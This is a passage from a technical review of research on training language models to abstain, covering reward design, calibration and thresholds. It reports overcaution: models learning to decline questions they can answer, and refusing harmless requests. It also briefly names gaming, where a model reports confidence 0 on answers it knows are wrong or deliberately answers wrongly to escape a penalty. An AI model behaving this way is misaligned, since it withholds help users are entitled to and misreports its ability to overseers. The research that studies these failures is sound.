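Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. The model had to begin its reply with one of two tokens, one that started an answer and one that ended the reply as a refusal. On 500 separate questions that the model was good at, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it was not abstaining for lack of ability.

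In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left the rest of the training unchanged. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, so the penalties on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones.

The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version almost stopped answering by step 10 and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, which most developers wouldn't wait through without a sign of progress. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, ending with a median answer probability of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65 on the easy questions.

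These experiments deliberately used mixtures on which answering everything loses points, and did not test free-form refusals. TruthRL did not collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on its training data. With retrieved documents, the accuracy-trained model got 60.3% of the CRAG test questions right, so answering everything would have earned a positive average reward at λ = 1. Without documents, the accuracy-trained model got 42.8% right, yet TruthRL still answered 55% of the questions. If TruthRL's training questions were similarly hard, a negative average reward does not always cause collapse.

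### How the algorithm can change the penalty

The standard version of GRPO can also alter the threshold when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven replies in a group of eight are abstentions and the other is a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the wrong answer has an advantage of

$$\frac{-1-(-0.125)}{0.33}\approx-2.65.$$

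With a penalty of 9, the numerator and denominator are both nine times larger, so the advantage is still −2.65. Replacing the wrong answer with a correct one would give an advantage of +2.65. When answers are this rare, a correct answer raises the probability of answering as much as a wrong one lowers it, whatever the penalty, so the threshold is 0.5.

With λ = 4.5, the penalty is meant to discourage the model from answering when $p$ is below 0.82. Once the model rarely answers, however, training pushes it to answer questions with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.82, and still pushes it to abstain when $p$ is below 0.5. Che and colleagues confirmed this effect by calculating the average update over all possible groups and by training a small classifier on signals from a real model. TruthRL avoids the problem because its penalty is already 1.

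Omitting the division removes this distortion but does not prevent collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov's runs omitted it, as did Che and colleagues' experiments on the full language models. Another common technique, discarding groups in which every reply earns the same reward and sampling new ones, does not help either. The discarded groups contributed no reward signal, so replacing them makes the collapse happen in fewer training steps but does not change its direction.

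### Avoiding collapse

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with generous rewards for attempts and reducing them once the model has improved. For abstention, this means starting with a penalty below the critical value and raising it as accuracy increases. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 could start with a penalty below 2.34, and if it reached 0.80, the penalty could rise towards 4. They tested the schedule only on the logic task. Three runs that began with a generous reward stayed at least 67% honest under a harsher one, while three that used the harsher reward from the start were at most 47% honest after 160 steps.

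This schedule keeps the model answering but may not teach it which questions to decline. In the GSM8K runs, models trained with penalties below the critical value answered nearly everything. Developers therefore also need to group questions by how accurately the model answers them when forced to, and check how often it abstains in each group. Neither a rising average reward, which can accompany collapse, nor a low abstention rate is enough to establish that the model abstains on the right questions.

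Che and colleagues' control suggests adjusting the training questions as well. With fewer very hard questions, the penalties on them would no longer outweigh the rewards for easy ones. Training would still need some hard questions, because the model learns to abstain only where answering loses points.

Several other methods from 2026 change the reward during training, as Bottman and Oblomkov describe in their survey of related work:

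- KARL separates an exploration stage from a later stage that calibrates abstention. Its developers found that a fixed three-way reward could lock in early over-abstention.
- AWA-RL adapts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds.
- TIAR bases the reward for abstaining on the model's sampled accuracy and adds it after the division by the standard deviation, so the division cannot distort it.
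- Arora and co-authors tested a baseline that keeps the reward for a safe fallback at a fixed multiple of the model's current success rate.

If the reward for abstaining is a fixed fraction of the model's average success rate, answering still gives a higher reward on average, which protects against the model learning to always abstain. But the confidence threshold for answering then depends on the model's current accuracy instead of how harmful a mistake would be. A developer would eventually have to return to a penalty for wrong answers that suits the model's use.

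Che and colleagues prefer to leave abstention out of training. Their model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a threshold applied after training determines which answers the user sees.

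## Training confidence and setting the threshold outside the model

Che and colleagues prefer an arrangement that uses an estimate $q$ of the probability that the model's answer is correct. A separate rule shows the answer if $q$ is above the threshold $t$ and "I don't know" otherwise, so a developer can change $t$ without retraining the model. How well this works depends on how close $q$ is to the model's forced accuracy, $p$.

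### Calibration and the Brier score

Confidence estimates are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Of the answers a model gives with a confidence of 0.7, 70% should be correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

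A calibrated model can still be useless for deciding when to abstain. If it gets 60% of questions right and reports a confidence of 0.6 every time, its calibration is perfect, but the rule shows every answer at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. Its confidence must also be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5.

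A proper scoring rule is a penalty that is lowest on average when the model reports the true probability. The best-known is the Brier score, $(q-a)^2$, where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the model does best by reporting $q=p$. For the question about when Mauritania joined the Arab League, which the model gets right 40% of the time, the penalties are:

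| Reported confidence | Penalty if correct | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Squaring the distance matters because if the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and $a$, its average would be $0.4+0.2q$, and the model would do best by reporting 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recent training rewards that are not proper, one of which uses the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Training with such a reward is not guaranteed to make a model calibrated.

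### Rewarding the answer and the estimate together

A model trained only to minimise the Brier score could cheat by giving an answer it knows is wrong with a confidence of 0, which earns a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

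$$R=a-(q-a)^2.$$

A model that reports $q=p$ earns $p^2$ on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Some proper scoring rules lack this property. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with $p=0.1$ would earn about −0.23 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. The deliberately wrong answer would earn more whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

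*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* proves a connection between this reward and three-way rewards. The three-way rewards are scaled so that a correct answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$ and an abstention earns 0, and the answer is shown only when $q$ is above $t$. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns $q-q^2/2$ and a wrong one loses $q^2/2$. These are half the RLCR rewards, so training with RLCR amounts to training for all thresholds at once, with equal weight on each.

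Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. The table compares this model with one trained only for accuracy, which was tested both alone and with a second model trained to predict whether its answers were right.

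| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on the others | AUROC on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy, plus a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR reduced accuracy almost not at all and gave the most accurate confidence estimates, but on unfamiliar datasets those estimates were still off by about 21 percentage points. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question from those datasets, the model's confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 1.

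The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Prompting the accuracy-trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence values a model produces. If a model almost always says 0.9 or more, a well-judged 0.4 may never appear in the samples. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence the model states during its reasoning. The estimates can also be coarse. An RLCR model trained for the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* gave only values with one decimal place, so thresholds of 0.82 and 0.88 would have had the same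 effect.

### Whether training to abstain selects questions better

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to abstain mostly don't choose which questions to decline any better than an external rule does. The paper sets the external threshold so that both systems have the same coverage, meaning they answer the same share of questions. Comparing accuracy at different coverage would be misleading. If one model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy, the second might also reach 99% on the 5% it is most confident about.

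At a coverage of $c$, the error rate among answered questions is

$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the starting model got wrong. Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the system declines 30, including 24 of those 40. Then $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.8, and 16 of the 70 remaining answers are wrong, or 23%. If training also corrects a net five of the remaining answers, the error rate falls to 16%, even though the system is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

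The researchers applied this to TruthRL, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the starting model got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for an external rule based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, but 84.6% for one based on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that it had learned to answer more questions correctly.

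This suggested a simpler recipe, which they call Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). A developer trains the model only to answer correctly, then applies an external threshold. The table gives average error rates at the same coverage as each abstention-trained model. The external rules in the table use a probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

| Method that sets the coverage | Its own error rate | Starting model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
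|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, which adjusts its rewards during training | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS with a probe has only a small advantage over TruthRL, and it comes from one model. Across three versions of TruthRL, TAPS had an error rate 5.1 points lower on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but 0.3 points higher on the other two models. The result is closer to a tie, though only TAPS lets the developer change coverage after training. Wei and colleagues more than doubled abstention by changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining, but when Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained it with the same three rewards, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases.

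Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe refitted after training kept most of its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Fitting the probe requires a set of checked answers, but running it adds little computation per question. Semantic entropy requires no labels, but the model must generate several answers to each question. These results cover only short factual questions.

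Matching coverage requires only that the confidence scores rank answers well. A developer who sets the threshold according to how bad a mistake would be must also know which scores correspond to, for example, a 75% chance of being right.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose the simpler approach of telling the model the threshold and letting it decide. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 checkpoints from OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at release. In the prompt, Moon instructed the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below $t$, and told it that an abstention would earn $t$ points. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $t$ is also the threshold under Chow's rule.

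Half of the prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

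At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Other changes to the wording also had large effects. At a threshold of 0.75, abstention was 35% and 10% under two paraphrases of the rule. It was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and just told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know.

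The line both mentions abstention as a possible reply and restricts the format, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. The format restriction alone probably didn't cause the result, since asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%. The result resembles Abstention Inflation, which Ling and colleagues found when a prompt offered "Unknown" as an option, but here the prompt also stated exactly when abstaining would be the better choice.

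### Tests for following a threshold

Moon divides compliance into three requirements. Abstaining must be an available reply, the model must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. The abstention rate measures only the first requirement.

Nobody can observe the model's own estimate directly. But if that estimate stays fixed, a model that follows the threshold can't increase its coverage as the threshold rises, and it can't answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke the second condition on 13.5% of questions on average, and one checkpoint did so on 40%. This is strong evidence that the checkpoints weren't following the threshold, although the stated threshold might itself have changed their estimates.

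With the line, decisions were nearly consistent, but passing the test doesn't prove that a model follows the rule. At a threshold of 0.5, the released OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, and it got 32% of those right when forced to answer. A model that estimated a 0.32 chance of being right on each of them would be calibrated and following the rule, but it would not account for differences between the questions that an external rule was able to use.

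To test the second requirement alone, Moon supplied the probability. The prompt gave a question, the model's own answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, the model should answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9. The checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, and 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer. Some checkpoints seem to have relied on their own estimate of whether the answer was correct about as much as on the stated probability, so the test does not fully isolate the comparison between probability and threshold.

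Two larger models were better at applying a threshold to a given number, with scores of 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4. But this ability is evidently not enough, because when the models had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

The third requirement was harder to test. On average, the checkpoints declined more correct answers than a rule based on their own self-assessment would have at the same coverage. This result varied with the checkpoint, the self-assessment question and how the grader recognised abstentions. For prompts without the extra line, more than a third of the replies that the main grader counted as abstentions contained no abstention in their first sentence.

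### Instruction wording and the size of the penalty

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) compared wording with stakes in another way. They removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models choose one of the remaining options or abstain. The prompt offered 4 points for a correct choice and 0 for abstaining, with a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong choice. The table shows how often six models still chose an option on questions they had always answered correctly when the correct option was included.

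| Model | Lowest and highest rate across the three penalties | Told only about the penalty | Also told to abstain if no option is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% to 13.2% | 23.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 14.8% to 15.5% | 23.4% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.6% to 27.8% | 41.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 45.5% to 46.8% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 9.1% to 10.2% | 31.2% | 9.1% |
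| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 12.1% to 13.6% | 21.7% | 13.6% |

In commercial models too, the wording of the instruction affected these rates much more than the penalty did. Changing the wording moved them by 8 to 30 points, and changing the penalty moved them by at most 1.5.

However, the flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence of a failure than Moon's result, because no remaining option was correct. Abstaining was therefore best at every penalty, and a model that recognised this should not have responded to the penalty's size. The three penalties imply thresholds of 0.11, 0.2 and 0.33, which would matter only if a model still gave some option a fair chance of being right. The more effective instruction also warned the models that the list might contain no valid answer, whereas Moon's extra line gave no information about the question.

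### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Moon also tried to teach the released OLMo 3 to follow thresholds by fine-tuning it on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Each prompt stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. The target response was an answer if the model's estimated accuracy was above the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. A second version used four thresholds.

| Stated threshold | Coverage after training on 0.5 and 0.9 | Coverage after training on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
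|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

The first model answered fewer questions at 0.3, a threshold it had not seen, than at the stricter 0.5. The second answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, and did better than always abstaining at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75. Neither model had learned a robust rule, and both answered about 93% of the questions when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" at a threshold of 0.75.

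The training data may partly explain this poor result, since only 3.3% of OLMo 3's questions had an answer as the target at a threshold of 0.9. The share was 29% for Qwen2.5-7B, and at a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, the same method raised that model's score from below to above the score for always abstaining.

Reinforcement learning can do better. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* uses a method called RLEC to train models on 30,000 questions, with thresholds $t$ drawn from the whole range between 0 and 0.9. An earlier attempt failed because it divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, which removed most of the information about the penalty. RLEC omits this division and multiplies all rewards by $(1-t)^b$, where $b$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Early in training, the large penalties at high thresholds teach the model to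 abstain, and scaling them down later keeps them from destabilising it.

As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Both changes were in the right direction, but accuracy fell short of the 90% required at the highest threshold.

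The researchers compared RLEC with an RLCR model whose answers they filtered by an external threshold. Averaged over thresholds and pooled over all questions, the external threshold scored slightly higher with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), and RLEC scored slightly higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). When the two 30-billion-parameter versions answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar. This agrees with the finding about TruthRL that training the decision to abstain does little to improve the choice of which questions to answer. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the larger model's accuracy on the questions it answered was about 37 percentage points below the requested level with either method, so moving the decision into the model did not correct for poor confidence estimates.

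### Recalibrating confidence for an external threshold

Moon's external rule used the models' own self-assessment. He first instructed the model to answer without ever abstaining. In a new chat, he then asked it whether the proposed answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as a score. On questions with known answers, he fitted a curve that converts this score into the share of answers that are correct. The rule showed an answer if the converted score was above the threshold.

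The table compares this rule with stating the threshold and adding the "I abstain" line. The last column uses the prompt's scoring scale, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and $t$ points for an abstention.

| Threshold | Coverage with the line | Coverage with the external rule | Accuracy with the line | Accuracy with the external rule | Advantage of the external rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
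| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.067 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.004, not distinguishable from 0 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | 0.006 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the external rule gave roughly 33 correct and 13 wrong answers per 100 questions, while the prompted models gave about 6 correct and 1 wrong. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, the prompted models were declining many questions they should have answered. The rule's advantage probably came from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear difference in how well the two methods chose which questions to answer when both answered the same number.

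Converting the raw score is essential. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 points, OLMo 3 lost an average of 0.89 points per question with a threshold of 0.75 on its raw score. Fitting the curve on 100 checked answers reduced the average loss to 0.04 points, and fitting it on 200 produced a small gain.

The curve also has to suit the questions. When it was fitted on TriviaQA and the threshold was 0.75, the rule answered 29% of PopQA questions and did worse than always abstaining, so fewer than three quarters of the answers it showed were correct. When the curve was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious but still beat the prompted models at a threshold of 0.5. This is probably because the same score corresponds to a lower chance of being right on PopQA's obscure subjects. A developer who can't get checked answers to the questions users ask would be safer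 fitting the curve on harder ones.

Preference training seems to distort confidence in a way that recalibration can correct. In all four model families, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Most of the increase disappeared when Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single number. After preference training, confidence still ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well as before, so it kept most of the information an external rule needs. The comparison covers related training recipes and does not identify which part of the preference data caused the change.

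Confidence training can also destroy that information. When Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to report its estimated accuracy, two of three versions output 29% for nearly every question, so a threshold of 0.75 rejected everything. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B.

### What an external rule can and cannot decide

An external rule makes each decision easy to inspect. If a user receives a false answer, the developer can look up the confidence and threshold to see whether the estimate was too high or the threshold too low, whereas a model's own "I don't know" leaves no such record. The rule also bases every abstention on an estimate of ability, not on compliance with a norm. The prompt's wording may still affect that estimate, and if the estimate is too low, the rule will withhold a correct answer just as an underconfident model would.

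A model may be confident about a dangerous answer, so an external threshold cannot be used to decide when a safety refusal is right. The developer still needs a separate check for hazardous requests, and must ensure that an instruction never to abstain, like the one Moon used to obtain answers, does not switch off safety refusals.

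## Asking the model to answer anyway or to give its reason

A grader who reads only "I don't know" cannot tell whether the model could have answered. She can learn more by making the model answer the same question, asking it why it declined, or reading its reasoning trace. Checking a forced answer against a stored answer gives her evidence about the model's ability. A stated reason or a trace may show why the model abstained, but it is much harder to verify.

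### Penalising abstention when forced answers are correct

In a paired test, the developer runs each question with a prompt that allows abstention and again with one that requires an answer. An abstention loses points if the forced answers are reliably correct. Let $k$ be the number of correct answers in $n$ forced samples, and $m$ the number that counts as reliable. Added to the three-way reward, the rule is

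$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for a correct answer}\\ -\lambda & \text{for a wrong answer}\\ -c & \text{for an abstention when } k\ge m\\ 0 & \text{for an abstention when } k<m.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the developer takes eight forced samples, requires seven correct answers, and sets both λ and $c$ to 1:

| Question | Correct forced answers out of 8 | Reward for abstaining | Estimated average reward for answering |
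|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Mauritania? | 7 | −1 | 0.75 |
| In what year did Mauritania join the Arab League? | 3 | 0 | −0.25 |
| What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the samples are independent, a model with a forced accuracy of 0.9 gets at least seven of eight right 81% of the time, so the test catches most needless abstentions on such questions. A model with a forced accuracy of 0.5 gets at least seven right only 3.5% of the time.

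The extra samples matter most when a model has stopped answering, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs with the largest penalty. If all eight replies to a question are abstentions, they all earn the same reward, whether or not abstentions are penalised, so every advantage is zero. The developer therefore has to include some forced answers in the group as well as penalising the abstentions. With five penalised abstentions and three correct forced answers, the average reward is −0.25, so each abstention has an advantage of −0.75 and each answer one of +1.25. The algorithm would need to account for the forced answers coming from a different prompt.

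### The closest published methods

No published training run appears to use exactly this reward, so it is best regarded as a proposal. The nearest method is AWA-RL, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, designed for models that search Wikipedia before answering. They first measure how often a version of the model that never abstains gets each training question right. If that share is $p$, the basic reward for abstaining is

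$$r_{\text{abstain}}=1-p^{\gamma},$$

while a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The researchers call γ, a number between 0 and 1, the "courage" factor. On a question with $p=0.3$, abstaining earns 0.7 when γ is 1 but only 0.21 when γ is 0.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for answering. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 therefore moves the break-even accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.25. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than the estimates predict and raises it when the model abstains less often.

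The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of questions that each require several facts. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of searching and reasoning. The last column compares each model with the one that earned nothing for abstaining, assuming its other answers stayed the same.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Extra abstentions that replaced a correct answer |
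|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% | |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% | 28% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% | 13% |

The fixed reward has a break-even accuracy of 0.2, close to AWA-RL's, so the better selection probably comes from using a separate estimate for each question. Without the initial fine-tuning, a fixed reward of 0.05 made the model abstain 99.9% of the time, while with AWA-RL and γ at 0.2 it abstained 24.6% of the time.

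AWA-RL requires an extra pass over the training questions and makes its estimates before the model learns to abstain. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using the answers already in each group of eight replies. It adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers that are correct. In a group with three correct answers, one wrong answer and four abstentions, this lowers each abstention's advantage from about −0.38 to about −0.88.

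If all eight replies are abstentions, the method has no attempts to learn from and makes no correction. Its estimate may also be too high, because a reasoning model can abandon attempts that are going badly and answer only when they go well. The reported benefit is small. TIAR scored better than an unadjusted three-way reward on 17 of *AbstentionBench*'s 31 question sets, slightly more than the half expected if the two methods were equally good. Each result came from one training run.

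*Abstain-R1* penalises abstention on every question labelled answerable, whether or not the model can answer it. Without this penalty, the model abstained on many more of these questions and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 point worked better than one of 0.5. This suggests that penalising needless abstention can work, but this penalty also encourages the model to guess when an answerable question is beyond its ability.

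### How a forced answer can mislead

A lucky guess can look like knowledge, especially on true/false questions. The 3.5% figure above holds only if the guesses are independent, but a model that cannot answer may give the same guess every time. It would get eight out of eight right on half the questions, and the test would penalise half of its justified abstentions. Asking about both a statement and its negation would help, because a model that always answers "true" would get one of them wrong.

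The size of this problem varies between models. When Ling and colleagues reran the questions that models had declined, this time without the "Unknown" option, accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across three models and two datasets. Assuming the models guessed at random whenever they couldn't work out an answer, they could have answered between 5% and 67% of the questions they had abstained on without guessing. The 5% was for GPT-5.4-nano on a set of formal logic puzzles, where its forced accuracy was not distinguishable from chance. Penalising all its abstentions on those puzzles would mostly teach it to guess.

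The wording of the forced prompt can also raise accuracy. Ling and colleagues kept the model's first attempt in the conversation, told the model that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors" and said it should overcome its limits. This gave the model a second chance and a hint that an answer existed. A fairer test would start a new conversation and change only whether the model may abstain.

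Even that change gives the model information about the answer when "Unknown" could be correct. Suppose a model can rule out "False" but cannot tell whether the facts prove a statement or leave it open. It will choose "True" when "Unknown" is unavailable, but this doesn't show that it could have chosen correctly among all three.

One of Ling and colleagues' examples may illustrate this. The model had to judge whether "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" follows from some premises. It reasoned that Jack could be a human who is not a phone, and answered "Uncertain". Without that option, it answered "False", which matched the dataset's label. But the reasoning behind its abstention showed only that Jack might not be an iPhone, which does not prove that he isn't one. For puzzles like this, a grader should also check the proof the model gives when forced to answer, or include matched puzzles that really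 have no answer.

How the other prompt offers abstention also matters. Moon cites work by Zong and co-authors in which an explicit "I don't know" instruction sharply reduced the share of questions Llama-3-8B answered. A model trained on one pair of prompts might learn to ignore that invitation to abstain but still respond to one worded differently, so developers should vary the wording. They should also leave hazardous requests out of the test.

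A model could escape the penalty by deliberately answering easy questions wrongly when forced to answer. Training would encourage this if the abstention's reward also applied to the forced answers, for instance because both were part of one conversation. Rewarding forced answers separately for being correct removes that incentive. A model could also learn on which topics abstaining is usually penalized and answer every question on them, which is harder to prevent.

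### Using the same test to measure selection

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, let a model decline questions in a first run, then force it to answer only the declined ones in a second run, which is shorter than repeating the whole test. From the results they estimate the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means the two probabilities are unrelated.

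The index is meant to stay the same when a prompt merely makes the model more cautious. Across five models, its normalised change between the least and most cautious prompts averaged 0.07, compared with 0.98 for the refusal rate. Increases and decreases partly cancelled out in that average, and the change for Gemma-3-12B was 0.42, so the index is not entirely stable. It could still help a developer check whether a penalty improved the model's choice of which questions to answer or only made it answer more.

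### Labelling the reason for a refusal

Forced accuracy shows whether an abstention was needless, but not why the model abstained. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with a special token that marks it as an answer or a refusal. One version had five refusal tokens, one each for requests that treat the model as human, have no determinate answer, lack information, raise safety concerns or need abilities the model doesn't have.

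The model assigns a probability to each token before it writes the reply. A developer can change how often the model refuses by setting a threshold for these probabilities, without retraining it. If incomplete questions and dangerous ones have separate tokens, the developer can make the model refuse incomplete questions less often without changing how it handles dangerous ones. Training worked better when it included harmless or answerable requests that resembled the ones the model should refuse.

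The labels in this experiment were based on the type of request, not on the model's performance. A separate set of refusals used questions about news after the model's cutoff date, which the model would usually get wrong. But no label recorded whether it could answer a particular question from before that date. To make a token mean "I do not know this", a developer would have to assign it based on the model's sampled answers. Von Recum and colleagues distinguish "cannot" from "should not", but their "cannot" category is too broad for this purpose because it also includes questions nobody can answer.

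Graders can check some reasons if they have the right information:

| Stated reason | What to check | A false reason this would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The facts do not settle the answer | A reference solution | Saying this about a puzzle that has a proof |
| I do not know the answer | Forced accuracy under the same conditions | Saying this about the capital of Mauritania |
| The answer would be dangerous | A separate judgment of the request | Saying this about the boiling point of chlorine |

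*RefusalBench* (2025) shows how a developer can obtain labels for defective questions. It alters questions in known ways, and the model should reply with the refusal code that matches the change. For instance, if a passage gives a car's price as $35,000 and the question is whether the car is expensive, the correct code is the one for questions with no factual answer. The developer must write or alter questions for each refusal reason, but then has the correct label for each question.

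A model's stated reason can be true without being the cause of its refusal. A model might decline every question about obscure birthdays because of the topic and add "I do not know the answer", which would usually be true. It would pass the check without using any estimate of its ability to answer. Asking the model for its reason afterwards has the same weakness. Ling and colleagues' models attributed nearly all their needless abstentions to the question, but the alternative they were offered was that they had found it too difficult and "gave up", and this wording may have made them less likely to choose it.

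### Training without the stock refusal sentence

The form of the replies to harmful requests in a model's training data can change which requests it declines. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided these replies into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining the danger. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the replies to the harmful ones. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound similar, such as asking where to shoot a good photo.

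The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied. XSTest-Safe and OKTest contain harmless requests, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful ones.

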